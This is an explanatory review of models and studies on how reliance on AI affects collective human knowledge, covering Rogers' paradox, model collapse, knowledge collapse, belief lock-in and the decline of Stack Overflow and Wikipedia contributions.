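Collins and colleagues next let the AI explore. When its exploration used few resources and usually succeeded, the population did much better, whether or not people checked the AI's answers. Rogers' result doesn't rule this out, because a good enough AI can take over exploring from people. When the AI explored often but usually failed, a population that didn't check the AI's answers did worse, while critical learners avoided most of the harm. The decline is harder to explain, because people should abandon a bad AI and return to exploring, and Collins and colleagues don't discuss why people didn't do so.

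An experiment with 1,155 people supports the more hopeful part of this result. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) asked participants to collect points by moving through a network. The best strategy was to accept three small losses early to reach much larger rewards, but people tend to avoid losses. In 15 populations without machines, only one of 600 participants discovered it. A program found it in less than five minutes by repeatedly playing 1,000 practice networks.

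Another 15 populations had three such programs in their first generation only, and each later generation learned from players of the previous one. In nine of them, people still used the strategy in every later generation. Most participants chose to learn from the highest-scoring player, which made a good discovery easy to recognise. However, the best strategy never changed and no program learned from people, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when people and programs learn from each other.

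Finally, Collins and colleagues assumed that relying on the AI erodes people's ability to explore. Each time people learned from it, their chance of exploring successfully fell by a tenth, a rate that was assumed rather than measured. After ten uses, the 66% success rate would be down to 23%. Critical learners who could copy only the AI settled at a lower level than critical learners without this loss of skill. If they could also copy other people, with a higher penalty but no loss of skill, the population gradually switched to doing so and remained well informed. A population that had settled at the low level also recovered after the AI was phased out.

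### Why the AI becomes as reliable as finding out is expensive

The AI in these simulations learns only from people or from the world. Le adds text that models write directly, which makes up a share s of the next model's training data. People write the rest. Those who explored write what they found, and those who asked the AI write what it told them. If a share h of people explore, the fresh share of the data is

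f = (1 − s)h.

The remaining 1 − f comes from the previous model, either directly or through people who asked it. Copying keeps a fact with probability σ, and the fact is still true when people use the new model with probability 1 − u. The model's accuracy is therefore

a_{t+1} = (1 − u)[f + (1 − f)σa_t].

As in Rogers' model, accuracy settles at 1 − c, the payoff from exploring, and so does everyone's payoff. Putting a = 1 − c into the equation gives the fresh share that keeps the AI at this level:

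f* = (1 − c)(1 − (1 − u)σ) / ((1 − u)(1 − (1 − c)σ)).

The share of people who must explore is f*/(1 − s). With perfect copying and no model-written text, it is the same as Rogers' share of explorers. For c = 0.3, the formula gives:

| Change (u) and fidelity (σ) | Explorers if s = 0 | Explorers if s = 0.5 | Largest possible s |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = 0.05, σ = 1 | 12% | 25% | 88% |
| u = 0, σ = 0.9 | 19% | 38% | 81% |
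| u = 0.05, σ = 0.9 | 29% | 58% | 71% |

The AI is right 70% of the time in every row. If a developer makes copying more faithful, people explore less until accuracy is back at 70%. If the effort of finding an answer independently were only a tenth of the value of a right answer, accuracy would settle at 90%. So this model predicts that AI will be least reliable on the questions people find hardest to answer for themselves, which are also the ones they have most reason to ask it.

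Model-written text doesn't change the AI's accuracy here, but more people have to explore to maintain that accuracy, twice as many if models write half of the training data. Beyond the limit in the last column, the AI would be less accurate than 1 − c even if everybody explored, so nobody would have a reason to ask it.

Le also simulated 4,000 people and 4,000 facts. The average payoff rose after the AI was introduced, because most people were still exploring and the AI was accurate. It then fell back to 0.70 as more people relied on the AI. An early study of such a population would overestimate the lasting benefit. Each simulated person wrote about one random fact per generation, which left about 37% of facts with no new human statement. To make up for these gaps, about 19% of people had to explore instead of 12%.

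### Why people must explore even if nothing changes

In the second row of the table, answers never change, but exploring is still necessary because each round of copying loses a tenth of the facts. Without explorers, only 35% of the original knowledge would be left after ten generations. But accuracy would fall below 70% well before that, and some people would start rediscovering the lost facts. When answers also change, explorers have to replace outdated answers as well as lost ones. The total, 29%, is slightly less than the sum of 12% and 19%.

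In Le's model, the result for a fixed world depends on new AIs learning only from what people and the previous AI have just written. Developers can avoid this by also training on an archive of old human text. People in a fixed world would then have to explore only for knowledge that the archive didn't contain.

### Unequal costs

The prediction that nobody benefits depends on exploring taking everyone the same effort. A doctor can check a claim about a drug much more easily than most patients can. Le therefore spread the effort of exploring evenly between 0 and 0.6, keeping the average at 0.3, and let models write 30% of the training data. Accuracy settled at 0.81, and the average payoff was 0.84, compared with 0.70 without the AI.

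People with an exploration cost below 0.19 continued to explore and supplied the fresh data, but gained nothing. Above that level, people with higher costs gained more. Someone with a cost of 0.3 gained 0.11, and someone with a cost of 0.6 gained 0.41.

Le concludes that the person who is indifferent between asking and exploring still determines the AI's accuracy. But who that person is now depends on how good the AI is, so the AI's design matters. Accuracy was 0.84 without model-written text and 0.76 when models wrote 60% of the data. Le's equations also imply that, in the main example, lowering copying fidelity from 1 to 0.9 would reduce accuracy from 0.81 to about 0.73. Since real people's costs differ, the claim that accuracy is independent of design seems the least realistic part of the result.

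### A model that repeats the majority answer

Le's basic model gives each answer as often as that answer appears in its training data. If 60% of statements about a fact are right, the model is right 60% of the time. By contrast, after a fact changes, a model that always gives the most common answer keeps giving the old one until the new one has a majority.

Le simulated this with nine statements per fact, again with equal costs. Accuracy still settled at 0.70, but the fresh share needed to keep it there rose from 12% to 32%, because the model changes its answer only when at least five of the nine statements are fresh. This happens in only 0.2% of generations if each statement has a 12% chance of being fresh, and in about one generation in eight if the chance is 32%. Until then, every copied statement repeats the old answer, so the model makes no gradual progress towards the new one.

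Preference tuning and low temperatures both push models towards their most common answer, so the majority version may be closer to how people use AI. For facts that change, the majority version suggests that people have to explore more than the basic formula predicts.

Le shows that checking an AI's answers can be a stable habit. Checking also works well when models write much of the data. If they write half of it and copying is perfect, an AI whose users all check its answers is right about 90% of the time. That is low enough for everyone to keep checking. If checking lowers a user's payoff by 0.05, the average payoff is 0.92.

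### Sending each person to a suitable source

Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?*, claim to resolve Rogers' paradox without asking people to check anything. They extended the simulation of Collins and colleagues to three AIs. One learned from the previous round's copiers, one from its explorers and one from everybody. When people chose among people and AIs at random, 57.8% of the population was right in the long run. When a program told each person whether to explore and whom to copy, 92.6% was right, even though the program could choose only among a person's ten nearest neighbours and two of the three AIs.

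If the survival rates were the same as in the original simulation, the maximum was 93%, so the routing was almost perfect. The program achieved this partly because it tracked how well every person and source was doing, which amounts to checking them all, and the paper mentions no penalty for doing so. The program also decided who explored, which helped because individuals couldn't leave that work to others as they do in Rogers' model.

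Bhatt and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 80 real people answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and could give up points to have an AI or another person answer instead. Participants were right 58% of the time when they chose for themselves who would answer, 61% when a program made suggestions they could ignore, and 65% when they had to hand over the next question on a subject after getting one wrong. A separate group of 20 without any help scored about 60%, so having helpers was of little use without guidance. The experiment supports routing as a way to answer questions, but it had no later generations and no AI that learned from the participants, so it can't show whether routing would keep enough people exploring.

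### When fast updates do harm

Collins and colleagues found that an AI which updates too rarely harms the population. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, each person receives one noisy piece of evidence about a fixed quantity at the start, and no evidence arrives later. People then repeatedly replace their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs around them, a process known as DeGroot learning. The AI forms a weighted average m of people's current beliefs and updates its output a according to

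a_{t+1} = ρa_t + (1 − ρ)m_t.

A low ρ means fast updating. People in turn give the AI's output some weight when they form their next belief. Everyone eventually agrees, ideally on the simple average of all the original evidence.

Segregation distorts this result even without an AI. Suppose that a majority group is twice as large as a minority, and that two people from the same group are five times as likely to be in contact as two people from different groups. The majority's evidence should count for 67% of the final belief, but it counts for 76%, because people in the majority hear mostly each other and also influence the minority. Now add an AI that gives the majority the correct weight of 67% in its training data. The formula of Acemoglu and colleagues gives these weights for the majority's evidence in the final belief:

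| Weight people give the AI | Fast updating (ρ = 0.01) | Slow updating (ρ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in both groups | 74% | 67% |
| 5% in the majority, 90% in the minority | 80% | 68% |

The AI's first output combines the original evidence in the right proportions. If it updates slowly, it keeps repeating that output and draws everyone towards it. If it updates quickly, it learns beliefs that segregation has already distorted and passes them back. The effect of this feedback depends on who listens to the AI. In the second row, the AI carries the majority's opinions to the minority while the majority barely listens to it, so beliefs end up more distorted than they would be without the AI.

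Developers rarely know exactly who relies on their model or how segregated its users are. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore ask whether any choice of training weights improves the result for every combination of reliance and across a range of segregation levels. They prove that a range of weights does so when ρ is above a threshold, but that below it none does, except possibly a few isolated values that a developer would have to hit exactly. Fast updating can still help in a particular case, as the first row shows, but developers can't rely on it.

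Giving the minority extra weight isn't a reliable remedy either. When both groups rely on the AI equally and only a little, the extra weight helps at moderate levels of segregation. It overcorrects when segregation is low, and it also makes the final belief worse when segregation is high.

The two studies disagree about updates because they make opposite assumptions about whether new information appears over time. In Collins and colleagues' simulation, the right answer changes and people keep exploring, so an old AI misses discoveries. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, all the evidence exists at the start and the truth never changes, so the oldest training data are the best, because later data contain the same evidence after people and the AI have distorted it. A developer would want frequent updates on who runs a company, but might do better to keep an early sample of independent opinions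 on a question whose answer stays the same. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that old web text helps with some subjects and harms others.

### One general AI or several specialised ones

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare a single global AI with two local ones. In their model, two groups each have first-hand evidence about only one of two topics. A local AI learns about its topic only from the group with the evidence, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. They prove that local AIs improve knowledge of both topics compared with having no AI, and that replacing them with a global AI worsens knowledge of at least one topic.

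The global AI does worse because it must use the same training weights for both topics. Favouring the first group helps with the first topic and hurts with the second. But local AIs have a large advantage in this model because their developers are assumed to know who is well informed. People without evidence also start with a belief of zero where the right answer is one, so the global AI in effect averages in a wrong opinion. A large language model could learn to rely on doctors about medicine and on farmers about crops, and the theorem doesn't cover an AI that weights people differently by topic.

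### When people count their own opinions twice

New evidence doesn't necessarily correct an AI's influence on people's beliefs. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models people who keep observing the world, with some error, and share their beliefs with an AI that combines those beliefs. They treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already includes what they told it. They become more confident, the AI learns this confidence from them, and the cycle repeats.

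Let n be the number of users, λ₁ the weight the AI gives each user's belief and λ₂ the weight users give the AI's. Each time beliefs travel from the users to the AI and back, their weight is multiplied by nλ₁λ₂. Qiu and colleagues prove that if

nλ₁λ₂ > 1,

the population almost certainly never settles on the truth. With 100 users and both weights at 0.2, the factor is 4, so ten such cycles multiply the weight of early beliefs about a million times. New observations add only a fixed amount each round and soon hardly count. Below the threshold, beliefs converge to the truth.

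Qiu and colleagues consider this a weak condition, since with 100 users both weights need to be only slightly above 0.1. But it applies only if the AI adds up its users' confidence. If the AI averages their beliefs, with weight 1/n each, the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, so people would have to trust the AI more than themselves. Double counting would also fall if people were warned that the AI's answer partly reflects their own earlier statements and took the warning into account.

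### The missing test on real users

Nobody has yet tested any of these equilibria on real users. Qiu and colleagues come closest to everyday use. In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, they found that the variety of concepts in people's messages dropped suddenly after the release of some new GPT versions and stayed lower. They would expect this if models were feeding people's beliefs back to them. But a new version can also attract different users or encourage different tasks, and variety rose over time in some cases. We also can't tell from less varied messages whether people have become less accurate or explore less.

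A direct test would need a task whose right answer changes from time to time. In each round, participants would either pay to find the answer or ask an AI, and the experimenters would retrain the AI on what participants wrote. Le's model predicts that average earnings would rise at first and then fall back to what explorers earn, unless participants differed in their costs or could check the AI's answers cheaply.

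## When reliance on AI leaves people worse off than before

In Rogers' basic model, copying can't lower the average payoff at equilibrium below what explorers earn, because an explorer's payoff doesn't depend on what others do. In much real work, though, people depend on what others contribute. A programmer who solves a problem without AI still relies on colleagues' code and on explanations strangers have posted online. If AI leads those people to contribute less, even someone who never uses AI can be harmed. In two models from 2026, this dependence can leave a whole population worse off than before AI arrived.

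### Shared work and declining AI quality

Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, consider people who work in pairs. Each person can work, have an AI do their share or do nothing. Human work costs the worker c_h in effort and is worth b, of which each partner gets half. AI work costs less effort, c_a, and is worth

a = b − m·x,

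where x is the share of the population that uses AI. The number m sets how fast AI quality falls as use increases, which is what the researchers mean by model collapse. People imitate whoever does better.

Without AI, people work only if b/2 is larger than c_h, since a worker keeps just half of what the work is worth. Baumann and colleagues call such tasks high-incentive and the rest low-incentive. Collapse is weak if AI remains the best choice even when everyone uses it, and strong if it doesn't. The border between the two is at m = min(b, 2c_h) − 2c_a. With c_h = 2 and c_a = 1.5, their examples give four outcomes:

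| Kind of task | b | m | Outcome with AI | Average payoff without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low incentive, weak collapse | 3.5 | 0.4 | Everyone uses AI | 0 | 1.6 |
| Low incentive, strong collapse | 3.5 | 2 | 25% use AI, the rest do nothing | 0 | 0.38 |
| High incentive, weak collapse | 4.5 | 0.4 | Everyone uses AI | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| High incentive, strong collapse | 4.5 | 2 | 50% use AI, the rest work | 2.5 | 2.25 |

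The researchers give transcription as an example of the first kind, code documentation of the second, medical diagnosis of the third, and journalism, fiction and research of the fourth. Their Theorem 1 is about the fourth kind. Whenever a high-incentive task settles into a stable mixture of human and AI work, the average payoff is lower than it was without AI.

In the last row, AI quality has dropped from 4.5 to 3.5. Someone who switches from working to using AI saves 0.5 in effort, but their own half of the benefit falls from 2.25 to 1.75, so they break even. Their partner also loses 0.5 and saves nothing. Since half of the population has a partner who uses AI, the average loss is 0.25. A little AI use would have helped, since the average payoff would be 2.53 if only one person in eight used it. AI use grows past that level because AI users save effort while others bear much of the damage.

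A faster decline in quality doesn't always cause a larger loss. With b = 4.5, the loss is greatest, at 0.5, when m is 1 and everyone uses AI. When m is 5, only 20% use it and the loss is 0.1, because people give up on a bad AI sooner. The population can also lose under weak collapse, since everyone uses AI and is worse off when m is between 0.5 and 1.

Habit can add to the damage. In another example, people spend 56% of their time on a routine task where AI helps and the rest on a high-incentive task with strong collapse. AI raises their average payoff by 0.40 if they choose separately for each task, but lowers it by 0.75 if habit makes them do both tasks the same way. Part of this difference comes from the starting point, because without AI the same habit makes people do useful routine work they would otherwise skip.

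The proof of Theorem 1 requires AI quality to fall far enough that some people return to human work, though the decline need not be linear. A developer whose newest model is worse can keep offering the previous one, so a lasting decline is most plausible where the right answers change. Baumann and colleagues also treat a stable mixture of human and AI work as a sign of harm. In their model everyone is identical, so only declining quality can produce such a mixture. Real people differ in skill and in how much effort a task takes them, so some would keep working without AI even if its quality never fell. The fact that journalists and AI both write news is therefore not evidence of harm.

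### Learning that also helps others

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) reaches a similar result with an AI that never gets worse. In the model, a good decision takes both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as one patient's condition. People make an effort mainly to understand their own case, but this also adds a little to what everyone knows. For example, a programmer who has fixed an unusual bug may post the solution. AI advice about the particular case removes the main reason for the effort, so people also stop adding to general knowledge.

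The model measures knowledge by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of the error. If a person makes effort e and AI advice has precision τ_A, their knowledge of their own case has precision

Y = 1/σ² + λ_I·e + τ_A.

Here 1/σ² is what they know without effort, and λ_I is how much they learn per unit of effort. The precision X of general knowledge changes from one generation to the next according to

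1/X_{t+1} = 1/(X_t + λ_G·I·e) + Σ².

I is the number of people who pool what they learn, λ_G is how much each unit of effort adds to the pool, and Σ² is how fast general knowledge goes out of date. A judgment is good enough if its error is smaller than one unit, which has probability G(X) for the general question and G(Y) for the particular case. In the simplest version, a decision succeeds only if both judgments are good enough, and people choose e to maximise

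G(X) · G(Y) − e^α/α,

where α sets how steeply the cost of effort rises. If g is the slope of G, the best choice satisfies

G(X) · λ_I · g(Y) = e^(α−1).

People therefore make more effort when there is more general knowledge, and less when AI advice is better. One person's contribution to X is too small to affect their own success, so nobody takes it into account.

Suppose that σ², λ_I and λ_G are all 1, that 100 people pool their knowledge, and that Σ² is 0.1 and α is 1.5. The equations then give these long-run results:

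| Precision of AI advice (τ_A) | General judgment good enough | Case judgment good enough | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 97% | 69% | 68% |
| 1 | 89% | 84% | 75% |
| 2 | 70% | 92% | 64% |
| 4 | 28% | 97% | 27% |

The deduction for effort is less than 0.01 in every row, so the last column nearly equals the average payoff. Moderately precise advice helps, but more precise advice leaves people worse off than they would be without AI. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on what people know without effort, the payoff has a single peak and falls once advice becomes precise enough.

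### When general knowledge disappears completely

The title's "knowledge collapse" is a more extreme outcome, in which X falls to zero. Whether this can happen depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward, which the model measures by the elasticity

ε = 1/(α − 1).

When the stock of general knowledge, X, is very small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², while the effort people choose is proportional to X^(ε/2). If ε is above 4, chosen effort falls faster than needed effort as X shrinks, so a small stock shrinks to nothing. A larger stock can survive if it stays above a tipping point, which rises as AI advice gets better. No positive stock can survive once the advice is precise enough. If ε is below 4, general knowledge declines but never disappears as long as the advice isn't perfect.

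An elasticity of 4 is very high, since halving the reward for effort would reduce effort by fifteen sixteenths. Complete collapse therefore requires an extreme response, but people can be worse off even with a weaker response, as in the table above, where ε is only 2.

The result also depends on the assumption that advice about a particular case is worthless without general knowledge. A patient can benefit from the right dose of the right drug without knowing how it works. Where people can follow good advice without understanding it, losing general knowledge would harm them less than the model implies.

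### Could AI or experts maintain the stock?

In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) object that nobody has measured ε and that it probably varies a lot. Doctors and engineers keep learning partly because of licensing rules, legal liability and professional pride. Kallel and El Louadi propose estimating the response by comparing workplaces that introduce AI at different times, but note that this would capture short-run changes in visible contributions rather than ε. They also treat a decline in the quality of AI advice as the model's most distinctive prediction. However, the model's equations hold the precision of advice fixed, so steady AI quality wouldn't refute the model.

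Their other main objection is that AI can itself produce general knowledge, such as AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures. It can also make human contributions easier, for instance by helping a programmer turn a private fix into public documentation. Acemoglu and colleagues consider AI discoveries in an extension on synthetic data, which adds a fixed amount τ_syn to the pool in each generation:

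1/X_{t+1} = 1/(X_t + λ_G·I·e + τ_syn) + Σ².

In that case, general knowledge can't fall to zero, although better advice still reduces it. They conclude that their main results hold unless synthetic data can fully replace human contributions. But even a much smaller contribution from AI can change whether people gain or lose. In the example above, suppose AI adds a fifth as much per generation as people did before AI. With the most precise advice, the success rate is then 88% instead of 27%, above the original 68%. The proofs and software flaws that models found in 2026 suggest that τ_syn is already positive in fields with good tests. It may be close to zero in fields such as local history, where somebody has to go and look.

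In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins argues that the model leaves out people who maintain knowledge for its own sake. Its agents live for one period and are all alike. Human groups include older people with decades of experience who teach the young, and AI advice doesn't remove their reason for doing so. Mathematically, such people have the same effect as τ_syn, and even a few would keep X from reaching zero. How far above zero they would keep it depends on how many there are and how much they can pass on. Robbins' remedy also needs new experts, who would eventually run out if young people stopped learning.

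### Making AI advice less accurate

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could limit the accuracy of AI advice by adding random noise. If general knowledge had fallen below the tipping point but could still recover, the regulator would first suppress the advice completely until knowledge recovered, then cap its accuracy permanently. The MIT Stone Center's plain-language summary, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), describes this two-phase policy as generally necessary. According to the paper itself, the first phase is unnecessary if enough general knowledge remains.

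The cap would be hard to set. In very large communities, the best level is 1/α of the level that causes complete collapse. Complete collapse is possible only if α is below 1.25, so the best level is then more than 80% of the level that causes collapse. A cap set 25% too high would therefore cause the collapse it was meant to prevent. Kallel and El Louadi add that no company has a reason to make its product worse and that countries would struggle to enforce a common limit. Improving how people pool knowledge looks much safer, because a larger I always raises the payoff in the model.

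### AI as a helper or a replacement

How people use AI may matter as much as how often they use it. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people who use AI as a complement, for suggestions, from those who use it as a substitute and let it produce most of the work. The paper starts from Henrich's model, where α is how far a typical imitator falls short of the most skilled person and β is how much imitators' results vary. (This α is unrelated to the one above.) In the paper's main comparison, using AI as a complement reduces α by 20% and β by 5%, while using it as a substitute halves both.

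With 1,000 learners and an α five times as large as β, Henrich's formula gives these results in units of β:

| Use of AI | Average shortfall from the person copied | Growth in skill per generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| Complement | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Substitute | 2.2 | 1.2 |

People who use AI as a substitute do best on average in any one generation, so others imitate them. But progress depends on the few people who surpass their model, and substitution makes such people rarer. In simulations, populations that used AI as a complement took 18 generations to overtake those that used it as a substitute.

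Competition between groups can keep substitutes from taking over. Zhong and colleagues divided 1,000 agents into three groups. In one simulation, 85% of contacts were within a group, and complements eventually spread everywhere because groups that used them progressed faster. Without separate groups, substitutes took over. In a larger set of runs with different settings, complements took over only when more than about 90% of contacts were within groups. Companies and professions may be that separate in some respects, but habits of using a popular chatbot spread easily between them. The researchers acknowledge that Henrich's model has little direct empirical support and that they assumed the effects of AI on α and β.

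### When careful work no longer pays

People may also stop contributing because they can't earn enough. Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, argues that buyers check how someone produced a piece of work only if

g · Δq > c_v,

where Δq is the extra value of careful human work, g is how reliably a check can identify it, and c_v is the cost of the check. If checking isn't worthwhile, buyers pay the same price for everything. Suppose that a carefully researched article is worth 10 and costs 7 to produce, while a quick AI article is worth 4. If half of all articles are careful, the average value is 7 and careful writers just break even. Any more AI articles push the price below 7. Careful writers then start to leave, which lowers the price further. Better AI articles would reduce the loss to readers but wouldn't necessarily replace the new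 facts that those writers had collected.

### What happened at Stack Overflow

The clearest evidence that people have contributed less comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared its weekly posts from January 2022 to May 2023 with those on four similar sites. Two were Russian and Chinese programming sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT. The other two covered mathematics, which early ChatGPT was bad at.

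Relative to these sites, posts on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 15% over the six months after ChatGPT's release, and by 25% by the end. The actual number fell from about 60,000 a week to 40,000. It had already been falling by about 7,000 a year since 2016, so it dropped as much in these six months as it previously had in nearly three years. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues regard 25% as a lower bound, because ChatGPT probably drew some people away from the comparison sites too. The evidence for a fall in questions alone is weaker. An earlier version of the study, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), estimated a fall of about 11%, which was only marginally significant.

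The mix of questions has since shifted from basic to advanced. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, had an AI model classify 54,600 questions about the programming language Python, 30 from each day between late 2020 and late 2025. Basic questions fell from an average of 33% of the total before ChatGPT's release to about 7% three years after it, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites two other studies that also found the remaining questions to be harder.

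These are shares, so they don't show that people ask more advanced questions than before. If the total number of questions has fallen by more than 72%, there are fewer advanced ones too. Han and colleagues also conclude that basic questions declined almost only on subjects with many earlier posts, which would have given a model more to learn from. Their estimates don't clearly support this. After ChatGPT's release, the weekly trend in the share of basic questions shifted down by 0.13 percentage points on common subjects and by 0.11 on rare ones. The shift on rare subjects wasn't statistically significant, probably because there were few questions about them.

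Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, looked at who changed their behaviour in the first year after ChatGPT's release. People who had mainly asked questions asked fewer and answered more, but askers accepted their answers less often, and the answers became more like ChatGPT's. People who had mainly answered questions answered fewer. They asked as many questions as before, but more of these were about new topics.

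Part of this shift could be a statistical artefact. The researchers grouped people by what they did in the year before ChatGPT's release, and anyone who happened to ask unusually many questions that year would tend to ask fewer the next, even without ChatGPT. The growing resemblance to AI answers is harder to explain this way, which suggests that some apparently human posts contain copied rather than fresh information, even though Stack Overflow bans AI-generated answers.

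### Weaker signs on Wikipedia

Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, studied 2,206 popular English articles created since January 2020. They had GPT-3.5 write an article for each title and split the real articles into two groups by how closely they resembled its version. They compared the groups over the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release. Among articles up to six months old, those that ChatGPT could imitate well lost about 29,000 views a month relative to the others. They also lost about seven edits a month relative to the others, but this was only marginally significant, and the effect on edits to older articles was close to zero.

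The gap opened mainly because the other articles gained views and edits, while the ones that ChatGPT could imitate hardly changed. ChatGPT may have drawn readers away from Wikipedia, but a year with more surprising news could have produced a similar gap. Another study, *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024), found no significant change in the number of editors for most languages. ChatGPT wasn't available for three of the five languages that did show a change. Acemoglu and colleagues cite Lyu and colleagues as evidence that people write less where ChatGPT is a good substitute, which is a stronger claim than the results on edits justify.

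### Did the lost posts matter?

Many basic questions on Stack Overflow had probably been answered before. In terms of Rogers' model, the people who answered them were rediscovering what others already knew, so a developer with an archive of the site loses little when they stop. But when a popular program changes, the first simple questions and answers about the new version contain information that an old archive doesn't have.

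Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posting fell among beginners and experts alike and that votes per post hardly changed, so the evidence doesn't suggest that only worthless posts disappeared. But votes don't measure difficulty. A simple answer can get many votes because thousands of people have the same problem, so stable votes are compatible with the later disappearance of basic questions. For AI training, it would be more useful to measure how many changes in widely used software get a correct public explanation, and how soon, which counts of all posts can't show.

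Programmers may also be solving the same problems in conversations with AI that researchers can't see. These conversations could provide a lot of new data. So many people use chatbots every day that there must be far more conversations than Stack Overflow ever had posts. A user may paste in a new error message, try the model's suggestion and report that it failed. When an AI agent runs the code itself, the record also includes a test of the answer.

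But conversations lack much of what made Stack Overflow useful. Other people can't see the answer, so they can't correct it, offer a better one or update it years later. Many users leave once their problem is solved, without saying what worked. None of these studies compares models trained on conversations with models trained on public posts, so we don't know how far one can replace the other. Conversations also belong to the company that runs the model, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out, whereas its competitors could learn from public posts too. The fresh share of training data could therefore rise for a company with many users while it falls for everyone who depends on the open web.
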